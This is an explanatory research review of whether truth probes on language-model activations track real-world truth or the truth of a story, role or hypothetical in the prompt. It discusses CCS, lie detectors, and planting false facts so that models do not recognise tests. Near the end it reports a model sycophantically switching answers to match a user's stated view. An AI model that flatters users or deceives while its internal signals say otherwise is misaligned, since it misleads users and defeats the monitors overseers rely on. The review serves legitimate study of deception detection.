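# Do truth probes in language models track the real world or the fiction in the prompt?

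## Truth probes and the different things "true" can mean in a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what text is likely to come next. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can record. A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes the activations for a statement and returns a score, high for true and low for false. Truth probes are appealing because the score does not depend on what the model writes. For example, a model told to play a flat-earther will write that the Earth is flat, but a user or a safety team may want to know whether anything inside the model still marks that sentence as false.

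Researchers have trained most truth probes on plain factual statements with no preceding text. Real prompts contain stories, hypotheticals, assigned roles and instructions. Each of these is a frame, which gives the reader a setting in which to interpret a statement. A sentence can then be true in that setting but false in the world, and researchers disagree about which kind of truth a probe tracks.

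### Where in the model a probe reads

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-13B. Each layer updates the vector at every token position by adding a correction computed from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Here h(i, ℓ) denotes the vector at token position i after layer ℓ. A probe takes one such vector, or an average of several, as input.

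Each vector in the model can depend only on the text up to its position, so the end of a statement is the first place where a vector can reflect the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama-2 models. They gave the models a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and ran them again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Then they copied vectors from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each copy moved the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. Three groups of vectors affected the answer: those over the name of the city, those over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark took the second group to hold the truth value, and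 their probes read from it, in Llama-2-13B after layer 15. In the largest model, the pattern appeared for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish vocabulary.

Probe results depend a good deal on the choice of layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction separating true from false emerges in earlier layers for factual statements and in later ones for reasoning tasks. It also found that a simple instruction to judge correctness changes both the geometry and how well a probe generalizes to new data. A probe result is therefore specific to a model, layer, token position and prompt format, and two studies that disagree may differ in any of these.

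### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs a set of labelled statements through the model, saves one vector x for each, and fits a rule that predicts the label. Nearly all truth probes are linear. They score a statement by the dot product θ·x, in which each number in x gets a fixed weight from θ and the results add up. The vector θ is the truth direction. The most common way to find it is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

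p(x) = σ(θ·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Fitting the probe means choosing θ and the constant b to minimize the average loss over the statements, where the loss is −log p(x) for a true statement and −log(1 − p(x)) for a false one. Usually, the fit also includes a penalty on large weights.

Marks and Tegmark proposed something plainer, the mass-mean probe. It needs no optimisation:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

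Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the true and false statements, so the direction θ runs from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones. The score is σ(θ·x) on centred data. Marks and Tegmark prefer this method because, unlike logistic regression, it does not tilt away from the truth direction to cancel interference from an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts in this way when the model encodes the two along directions that are not at right angles, which helps on the training data. The tilt also helps when the test data come from the same source, so in that case Marks and Tegmark insert the inverse of the covariance matrix, giving σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x). For two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, this coincides with logistic regression. A third method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), finds a direction without labels by requiring opposite scores for a statement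 and its negation.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier could find a "truth direction" in anything, given thousands of numbers per statement. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B after replacing its weights with random ones. On held-out statements about animals, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, close to guessing. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0.

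Those figures are AUROC values, the measure most of this literature uses. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the sign of every score would change the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.25. A value below 0.5 is called an inversion, because the probe ranks false statements above true ones more often than the reverse. At 0, it ranks every false statement above every true one.

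AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, not on the threshold at which it switches from "false" to "true". This is convenient because a new prompt can shift all scores up or down together. But a probe with a perfect AUROC may label every statement in a new setting as true, which would be unacceptable for a monitor in daily use.

### The Geometry of Truth and its statements

Truth probes trained before Marks and Tegmark's had failed on, for instance, sentences containing the word "not", which suggested that they were detecting something that merely accompanied truth in their training data. To address this, Marks and Tegmark kept their datasets simple. One says that a city is in a country, using cities of more than 500,000 people. For its false versions, they drew wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true ones, so that a sentence ending in "China"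 is no more likely to be true than any other. Another dataset gives English meanings for Spanish words. Two more compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, using "is larger than" or "is smaller than". They also added negated versions of the city and vocabulary statements, pairs of city statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier collections of claims from earlier work.

The important results come from training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. Probes trained only on the number comparisons labelled more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly in Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, with each of the three fitting methods Marks and Tegmark used. Training on statements together with their opposites generally helped. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may also encode something like "close association" (Beijing goes with China). That association is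 present both in "Beijing is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false, so training on both kinds of statement stops the probe from relying on it. They also changed the models' true-or-false answers by pushing activations along the probe's direction.

On average, transfer improved with model size. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model they separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that small models encode surface features and larger ones encode more abstract properties, possibly truth itself. Later work by Bao and colleagues gives this some support. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes succeeded on no topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with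 the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. However, Bao and colleagues set a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

A replication posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, *how well do truth probes generalise*, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat with 18 datasets. Probes on early layers did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy available to probes trained on the test dataset. The best, a difference-of-means probe, recovered about 93%. Its training data came from a task of choosing the right topic label for a text, so "true" meant "correct answer", a meaning that Marks and Tegmark had explicitly excluded from their own definition.

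*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) tested whether the wording of the statements could explain these scores. Garg trained classifiers only on short strings of letters and words from each statement, without a language model. Within a single dataset, the classifiers mostly scored near chance, but they reached 0.97 to 0.99 accuracy on the two number-comparison datasets. In those, a sentence that begins with "ninety" and ends with "fifty" is true whenever it says "larger". A high score from a probe trained and tested on them is therefore very weak evidence that the probe detects truth.

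Transfer came out much better, as these figures from Garg for mass-mean probes show:

| Trained on → tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both number datasets → Spanish vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities → negated vocabulary | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities → negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

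The upper two rows are good evidence that the probes detect something that is not evident from the text alone. The lower two show that a probe trained on only one polarity can do worse than chance on the other. In the third row, the larger model also does worse than the smaller one, so larger models do better on average but not on every transfer.

Marks and Tegmark also tested a subtler explanation, that truth probes track the probability the model assigns to a text. Truth and probability correlate positively in their city statements (0.85) and negatively in the negated ones (−0.63), because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements where truth and probability disagree. This is evidence against the probability explanation, but Marks and Tegmark say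 that their statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their datasets also contain no statements with a frame in front, so the results don't show how the same probes behave inside a story.

### Five things a truth probe might track

Real-world truth is whether a statement holds in the actual world, whatever the prompt contains. Frame truth is whether it holds in the story, hypothetical or worldview that the prompt sets up.

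The prescribed answer is the answer the prompt calls for, and it can differ from both what is true in the real world and what is true in the prompt's fiction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, uses a game in which the prompt sets an access flag to 1 and instructs the model to tell allies the value and give rivals the opposite. The prescribed answer to a rival is therefore 0, even though the flag is 1 in the game. The flag exists only in the prompt, so its true value is whatever the prompt stipulates. Jayabahu also labels the model's actual answer separately, because a model may not follow the prompt.

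Default belief is what the model consistently says when it answers as its ordinary helpful assistant, with no assigned role and no incentive to lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) measure it by sampling five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt. They discard questions the assistant gets wrong, so default belief always matches real-world truth in their data. The two can differ elsewhere, as when an assistant consistently denies an event that happened after its training data ends. The researchers count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts the default belief, because users see the same false content whatever produced it. This definition depends on what a detector should catch, and someone interested in whether a character is sincere would choose a different one.

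Likelihood, finally, is how probable the model rates the statement as a continuation of the text before it.

Three cases show how these targets differ. The last uses a system prompt from von Klinski and colleagues, "You are a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer". Ptolemaic astronomy is the ancient theory that the Sun circles the Earth. Each entry gives the output of an ideal probe for that target.

| Candidate target | "The city of Paris is in France", no prompt | "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street", no prompt | "The Earth travels around the Sun", after the astronomer prompt |
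|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world truth | true | not true: there was no such man | true |
| Frame truth | true (no frame, so the actual world applies) | true, if the reader supplies the stories | false |
| Prescribed answer | none; "true" if someone asks | none; "true" if someone asks | "false" |
| Default belief | true | true, perhaps with a note that Holmes is fictional | true |
| Likelihood | high | high | low |

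The Paris column has the same value in every row, as would a column for nearly every statement in the classic training sets. A probe that scores well on those sets could therefore be tracking any of the five targets.

The Holmes sentence is harder to classify. Strictly, it is not true of the actual world, but most people would accept it as shorthand for "in Conan Doyle's stories", and an assistant would ordinarily do the same. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) even counts fictional truth as one of five types of truth. A high score for this sentence would show that the probe does not follow strict real-world truth, but it would not show that the prompt had any influence, because there was no prompt.

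The astronomer example gives the sharpest split, with real-world truth and default belief on one side and frame truth, the prescribed answer and likelihood on the other. A single probe score is hard to interpret because the prompt may have shifted every score, so the natural test is to score many true and false statements under the same prompt and compute the AUROC against real-world truth. A value near 1 means the probe tracks real-world truth or default belief, a value near 0 means it tracks one of the other three, and 0.5 means it ranks true statements against false ones no better than chance. The test needs statements on which the two sides disagree. A Ptolemaic astronomer agrees with modern science that the Moon circles the Earth, for example, so that statement can't show which side the probe tracks.

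If the result is inverted, the probe could still be following any of the remaining three, and other prompts are needed to distinguish them. In Jayabahu's game, the prescribed answer conflicts with the stipulated fact. Von Klinski and colleagues use a prompt in which a character, Nora, privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but leave open whether she would ever say so. This prompt has a frame truth but no prescribed answer.

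### Report or story

This concern predates most of the experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of documents. On this view, the model infers from the prompt what kind of world would contain such a text, and continues the text accordingly. The user can supply only the text of a claim, not the fact itself, so the model may treat the claim as a report or as something else. In the paper's example, a prompt opens with the title of a definitive textbook on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The title could belong to a serious book or to an April Fools' post, and if the model infers that it is a joke, it will continue the text as a joke. Similarly, a model might treat a video with small violations of physics as a scene from an animated film.

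Hubinger and colleagues expected this to be a minor problem, solvable with more context such as dates, web addresses and corroborating reports. But it is hard to know whether the added context has worked. One of their prompts got GPT-3.5 to produce what looked like a real attempt at a research report, but they concede that one cannot tell from the text whether it was the model's best attempt.

By late 2026 the question had become practical for people who test AI systems. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so testers would like it to accept a false description of its situation. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, try to train a model to treat any fact in a designated part of the prompt as it treats facts it already knows, "instead of role-playing a model that just believes the fact". Both kinds of model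 could give the same answers, so a truth probe seems the obvious way to tell them apart. The planted falsehood should score as true if the model accepts it as fact, and as false if the model is only role-playing. This works if the probe tracks what the model would say outside the role, but a probe that tracks frame truth would give the falsehood a high score in both cases.

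## Why a probe's training does not settle which truth it reads

A planted falsehood would be a clean test if a probe's training singled out real-world truth. Researchers mostly train probes either by fitting them to labelled statements or by requiring their scores to respect the logic of truth and falsehood. A probe trained either way could still track frame truth, meaning what is true within the prompt's fiction. This is easiest to see for the second method, because its whole training signal can be written in one line of algebra.

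### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS for settings where nobody can supply reliable labels. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

CCS starts from a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher turns each question into a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to make one text, x⁺, and "No" to make the other, x⁻. One of the two is true, but the training data do not label which. The researcher runs both texts through the model and saves the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

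Every x⁺ ends in "Yes" and every x⁻ in "No", and a probe could pick up that difference far more easily than truth. CCS therefore normalizes the two groups separately. It subtracts the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, does the same for the "No" activations, and usually rescales both groups. The two groups then have the same centre, so the probe should no longer be able to tell them apart by their final word.

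The probe itself is linear, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where φ̃ is the normalized activation. Fitting it means choosing θ and b to minimize the average of this loss over all the questions:

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term favours confidence by pushing the lower of the two scores towards 0. To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and takes a result above 0.5 as one answer and below 0.5 as the other. The loss does not determine which answer is "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test data and kept the more accurate one, so a CCS probe cannot score below 50%.

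CCS is trained without labels. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after a correction for bias towards one label) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

One of the tests came close to using a frame. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the probe ignores a misleading context, but a prefix of correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way, so the drop may have come from the unusual format and not from the falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the probe read. Those CCS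 scores came from the encoder, which processes the input. In the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### Two probes with the same loss

Suppose the questions come after the prompt that asks for a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer. One probe scores answers by real-world truth and another by what the astronomer believes. Each gives 0.9 to the answer that is true by its standard and 0.2 to the one that is false.

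| Question | Real-world probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Frame probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss, either probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Earth travel around the Sun? | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Does the Sun travel around the Earth? | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Does the Moon travel around the Earth? | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Is the Earth flat? | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.05 |

For the first question, the losses work out as follows:

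Real-world probe: [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)]² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

Frame probe: [0.2 − (1 − 0.9)]² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

The probes disagree on half the questions but have the same average loss, because swapping the scores of x⁺ and x⁻ on any question leaves the loss unchanged.

More logical constraints would not obviously settle which truth a probe reads. Burns and colleagues suggest that "and" statements could show which end of a direction means "true", but in a consistent story, too, "A and B" is true only if A and B both are. In a story that reverses every answer, the real-world probe and the frame probe are the same probe with opposite signs, so their AUROCs against real-world truth add up to one. Choosing the sign by accuracy would then make either probe look successful.

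Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved something much more general. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for instance by whether the question has an even number of letters. Set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h, which is also 0. The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answers are exactly h. A second theorem covers imperfect probes: for any CCS probe and any pattern of answers, there is another probe with that pattern and the same loss. (The proof uses a slightly corrected loss, because the original checks for scores near 0 but not near 1.)

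The theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can follow the letter-counting rule only if the activations encode it along some direction, and they probably don't. Frame truth is a more plausible alternative, since a model that writes convincingly in character must have some information about what the character believes.

CCS tends to find whatever feature stands out most. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran it on Meta's LLaMA-30b, using plain statements paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probes had learned to detect the word "not", which the normalization should have hidden.

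### A few candidates or a great many

Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, did not expect CCS alone to isolate a model's own view. He hoped that a model would represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what the model takes to be true and what a person would say. One could then list these features and choose among them with very little extra information. For example, on a question that no human can answer, the feature for what a person would say should stay near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own view might be close to 0 or 1. This test would not rule out frame truth, though, because fiction can give definite answers to such questions, as when a novel states that there is life on Europa.

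Farquhar and colleagues tested what label-free methods find when the prompt contains a rival to the correct answer. They used CCS and two simpler methods that ignore logical consistency. One takes the direction in which the contrast pairs vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA), and the other sorts the pairs into two clusters. Their main model was DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, and they ran each method from 50 random starting points.

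The first experiment tested three methods on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each text. All three fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

The second experiment replaced the random word with a person's view. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews and adds, "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." A line after the review says that Alice thinks it is positive or negative, chosen at random. The prompt then asks "What do you think?" and the contrast pair completes the reply. Again the methods did poorly at recovering the review's actual sentiment, but they recovered Alice's opinion with high accuracy. A plot of the activations showed the texts grouped mainly by her opinion, with smaller groups inside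 for the actual sentiment, so the correct answer was still present but less prominent.

The design doesn't establish that the probe follows frame truth. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matches the one in Alice's opinion. The prompt also makes agreement with Alice the likely continuation, so a probe that tracked likelihood would give the same result.

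A third experiment avoids the matching words. The task is to choose a text's topic, and the prompt contains three worked examples in which Alice answers. She gets the album right but names the wrong topic for both companies, because she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The prompt doesn't include her view on the final text. Half of the test texts were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues used the other half to fix each probe's sign so that they could detect a reversal on the companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies while doing well on everything else. The two simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic.

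Farquhar and colleagues describe this as recovering Alice's implicit opinion. According to the prompt, however, she avoids the word even when it would be the usual answer. She may still think the text is about a company, and nothing in the prompt makes it about anything else. The contrast pair also ends with "Alice says" and a choice, so the wrong topic correctly reports what Alice would say. In this report's terms, these probes tracked the prescribed answer, not frame truth. The result still weakens the case that CCS reads real-world truth. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

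Both effects were weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model that Google had tuned to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times to produce a similarly clear result, and the anti-capitalist prompt did not lower accuracy. Today's assistants have had far more instruction tuning, so the effects may not be the same size in them as in Chinchilla.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt Burns's hope that the candidates will be few. They argue that a model can better predict internet text if it represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. Their argument rests on what would be useful to a model, and their experiments don't count the features. It is quite plausible for training as a whole. For a single prompt, Burns could answer that a model has little reason to represent the views of people the prompt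 doesn't involve. But a story does involve its characters, so the model has reason to represent their views, and those are the rival candidates a user wants to rule out.

### What labels can and cannot fix

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a similar gap remains even when probes are trained with labels. They followed Azaria and Mitchell's method of training small neural networks on labelled statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. The probes scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but 37% to 41% on negated versions of those facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training set raised the score on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

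Marks and Tegmark later showed that better datasets help a great deal with negation. But Levinstein and Herrmann also object more broadly that people can reliably label only statements whose truth is clear and settled. Among those statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists or believed by some particular person. Separating truth from all of these properties would require contested or obscure statements, whose labels would be unreliable.

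Frame truth is another such property, but it is easier to remove than most of the others. A researcher can put the astronomer prompt before the statements and keep the real-world labels, so that a probe that tracks truth in the astronomer's frame has a high loss. The information needed to predict the real-world labels may well be available, too. Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, including those with Alice, though they give its accuracy on the training data, which tends to overstate how well a probe does on new data.

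Training a probe on real-world labels creates a different difficulty, which Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate with an investor who relies on an uncle for stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the investor does the opposite of what he advises and forecasts very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but they are not what he believes. Similarly, the probe learns whatever transformation of the activations reproduces its labels. It could succeed under the astronomer prompt even if the model made no use of the real answer there. A high score would show that one can recover the real-world answer from the activations, but not that the model regards the astronomer's claims as false.

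### Four standards for a belief, applied to fiction

If neither logic nor labels are enough, a representation would need something else to count as something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They do not discuss fictional prompts at length, but we can work out what each standard would require there.

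Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the answer is known and the model should know it. The standard is used because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But a model writing the astronomer's lecture performs well by tracking what the astronomer would accept, which can differ from what is true in the real world. The standard doesn't specify whether the tester should mark answers against the world or the story.

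To be coherent, the representation should be consistent, extend to combinations such as "A and B", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein give "true at world w", where w is a possible world, as an example of something coherent that is not belief. A carefully written story comes close to describing such a world, though real stories have gaps. Conan Doyle never settled whether Holmes had an even number of hairs, so neither "yes" nor "no" is true in the stories, and a probe that scored both as 0 would have a consistency loss of (0 + 0 − 1)² = 1. But Holmes did not exist, so the actual world has no answer either, and questions like this rarely help to separate truth in the story from truth in the real world.

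Uniformity requires a single way of decoding to work across subjects. If the same direction means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two decodings. A direction for real-world truth would be uniform if it kept working inside stories. A direction for truth in whatever setting the prompt establishes would also be uniform, because that setting is the actual world when the prompt has no fictional frame. Testing for uniformity can therefore expose a probe that works on plain statements and gives noise in fiction, but it can't distinguish between these two directions.

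Use is the most promising of the four. It requires the model to draw on the representation as a belief when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and watching how the output changes. But frame truth also shapes the output, at least within the story. Herrmann and Levinstein note that an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would act on them quite differently, so a change in the text is hard to interpret without knowing the model's goal. For fiction, a better test would examine what the model does outside the story. If the astronomer's cosmology also affects how the model plans a satellite launch for the user, the model is using it for more than writing a character's lines.

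Herrmann and Levinstein also briefly discuss how beliefs should change during a prompt, but they leave open whether to make this a further standard. The usual rule in probability theory is conditionalization. If someone's degrees of belief before learning E are P₀, then afterwards they should be P₀(· | E), the old probabilities given E.

Under this rule, someone who reads "the bridge is closed" (E) in a traffic report and trusts it now believes P₀(· | E). Someone who reads E in a novel learns only that the novel contains the sentence, and does not change their route to work. But if asked what is true in the novel, the second reader will also answer roughly according to P₀(· | E), saying that the ferry is busy and the characters will be late. A probe that returned these probabilities would therefore not show which reader the model resembles.

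### Why a truth direction forms at all

Although training a probe does not settle which truth it reads, language models might still develop a marker for real-world truth in particular, which a probe would then be likely to find. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that a truth direction forms because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects an error can then predict the text better by raising the probability of further errors.

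To test the premise, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each event was. About 2.1% of the events counted as certainly false. Among pairs of events from the same article, both were false in 0.09% of cases, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This evidence is fairly indirect, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as not having happened. An accurate report that a minister did not resign can therefore contain an event labelled false.

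The theory itself uses a toy world. Each training text has four parts, x y x′ y′, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the model can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is reading, it can predict y′ better. With very many possible attributes, the saving equals the uncertainty about which kind of text it is:

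H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit if half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a one-layer transformer could do this. After training, "France's capital" contributes the output vector for "Paris" minus its own vector. "Paris" contributes the vector for "France's capital" minus the output vector for "Paris", so the two contributions largely cancel when they occur together. If the text has "Rome" instead, nothing cancels, because "Rome" contributes the vectors for Italy's capital and for "Rome". With all the weights equal to 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

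The layer then rescales its vector to a fixed length. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so rescaling leaves the rest of its contents relatively larger, including the prediction for the next attribute. The model is therefore more confident after a true statement than after a false one. The rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true text from false text, which it cannot do before that step.

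In a version where all the weights could change, with 512 subjects and ρ at 0.99, training had two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of examples, the model memorized the facts and predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. The truth direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute in false texts. When trained without false texts, this version never developed the direction. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases.

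"True" in this account means "matches the attribute that appeared most often in the model's training data". In a text full of falsehoods, the comparison with memory should still mark each one as false, which supports the view that the probe reads real-world truth. But the model also carries that mark forward because it is trained to predict what comes next, so a true statement surrounded by falsehoods should score lower than it would alone. Scores for false statements should fall too, and nothing in the mechanism would make them higher than the scores of true statements in the same place.

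Ravfogel and colleagues checked part of this in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the model gave the correct final word a probability 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. They partly reversed the effect by pushing activations along the truth direction. This result concerns the model's predictions, so it doesn't show how a probe would rank statements that follow false ones.

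The toy world also differs from most fiction in that its falsehoods are random, so a model that recognises a false text can only lower its confidence. The falsehoods in a story or a worldview fit together, and someone who knows Ptolemaic astronomy can predict most of what the astronomer will say. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real falsehoods follow their own patterns. If there are 1,000 possible attributes, picking one at random adds about ten bits of prediction loss (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). A model that can work out the attribute from the worldview avoids nearly all of that loss on each claim, whereas the truth marker in the toy world reduces it by at most one bit. If training to predict text would produce a marker for real-world truth, it should therefore also produce one for frame truth, wherever the training data contain enough of the worldview for the model to learn it.

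## Transfer tests between facts, fiction and other kinds of statement

Researchers can look for a marker of frame truth without putting a story in the prompt. They train a probe on factual statements, such as ones about geography, and test it on sentences about characters from famous novels. If the probe still works, the two kinds of statement probably share a truth direction in the activations.

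### Five kinds of truth

The broadest test of this sort comes from Ying and colleagues. They hypothesize that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work for almost any statement to others that work for only one kind. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | Water has the formula H₂O | Water has the formula CO₂ |
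| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information: "This is not wrong." | The same action: "This is wrong." |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for the first four kinds, about 600 true and 600 false for each. Some false versions add "not", some change a number and some use a wrong name, so a probe can't succeed by detecting a single word. Except in the ethical set, each statement appeared as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the probes were logistic regressions on its activations after layer 33 of 80, averaged over the reply.

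Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own kind of statement, and the five transferred to one another almost as well. A probe trained on definitions, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. These figures are somewhat favourable because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type based on how well probes transferred among these same sets.

So a probe trained only on facts ranks "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true in Tolkien's novel, above false claims about fiction. As with the Holmes sentence, strict real-world truth cannot explain this. On a strict reading, "Peter Pan cannot fly" is arguably the more accurate of the two Peter Pan sentences, because nobody called Peter Pan has ever flown. Default belief can explain the result, and so can frame truth if the model supplies the story from memory. Likelihood could also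 explain it, at least for the false versions that substitute a wrong name.

But AUROC ignores the threshold, and here it compares fictional statements only with one another. If true and false factual statements score 4 and −4, true and false statements about fiction might score 3 and −3, or −1 and −7. Both give an AUROC of 1, but a monitor with its threshold at 0 would accept the Frodo line only in the first case. The published rankings do not distinguish these cases. They do show that truth in a story and truth in the world shift the score in the same direction, so a high score alone is poor evidence that a model treats a statement as being about the actual world.

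### Two kinds of lie that break the pattern

Ying and colleagues also tested two sets on which the same probes failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each.

The first set concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again after a short biography of the user, such as a Stanford physics professor who is confident that the answer is D. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. Ying and colleagues count each switch as a lie and pair it with a case in which the same user favours the model's original answer.

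These may not all be lies. A model that defers to a professor may have changed its estimate of the answer, and a probe that tracked its current estimate would then correctly score the new answer as true. The model switched less often when it was confident, which fits this reading, although keeping only the questions it had first answered correctly gave similar results. Instruction tuning also seems to reduce probe performance on sycophancy. Probes trained on the four kinds other than ethics reached 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70B and the 8B Llama models without instruction tuning, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the tuned versions. Two Qwen models showed the same difference, but only when the probes were fitted with a heavier penalty on large weights.

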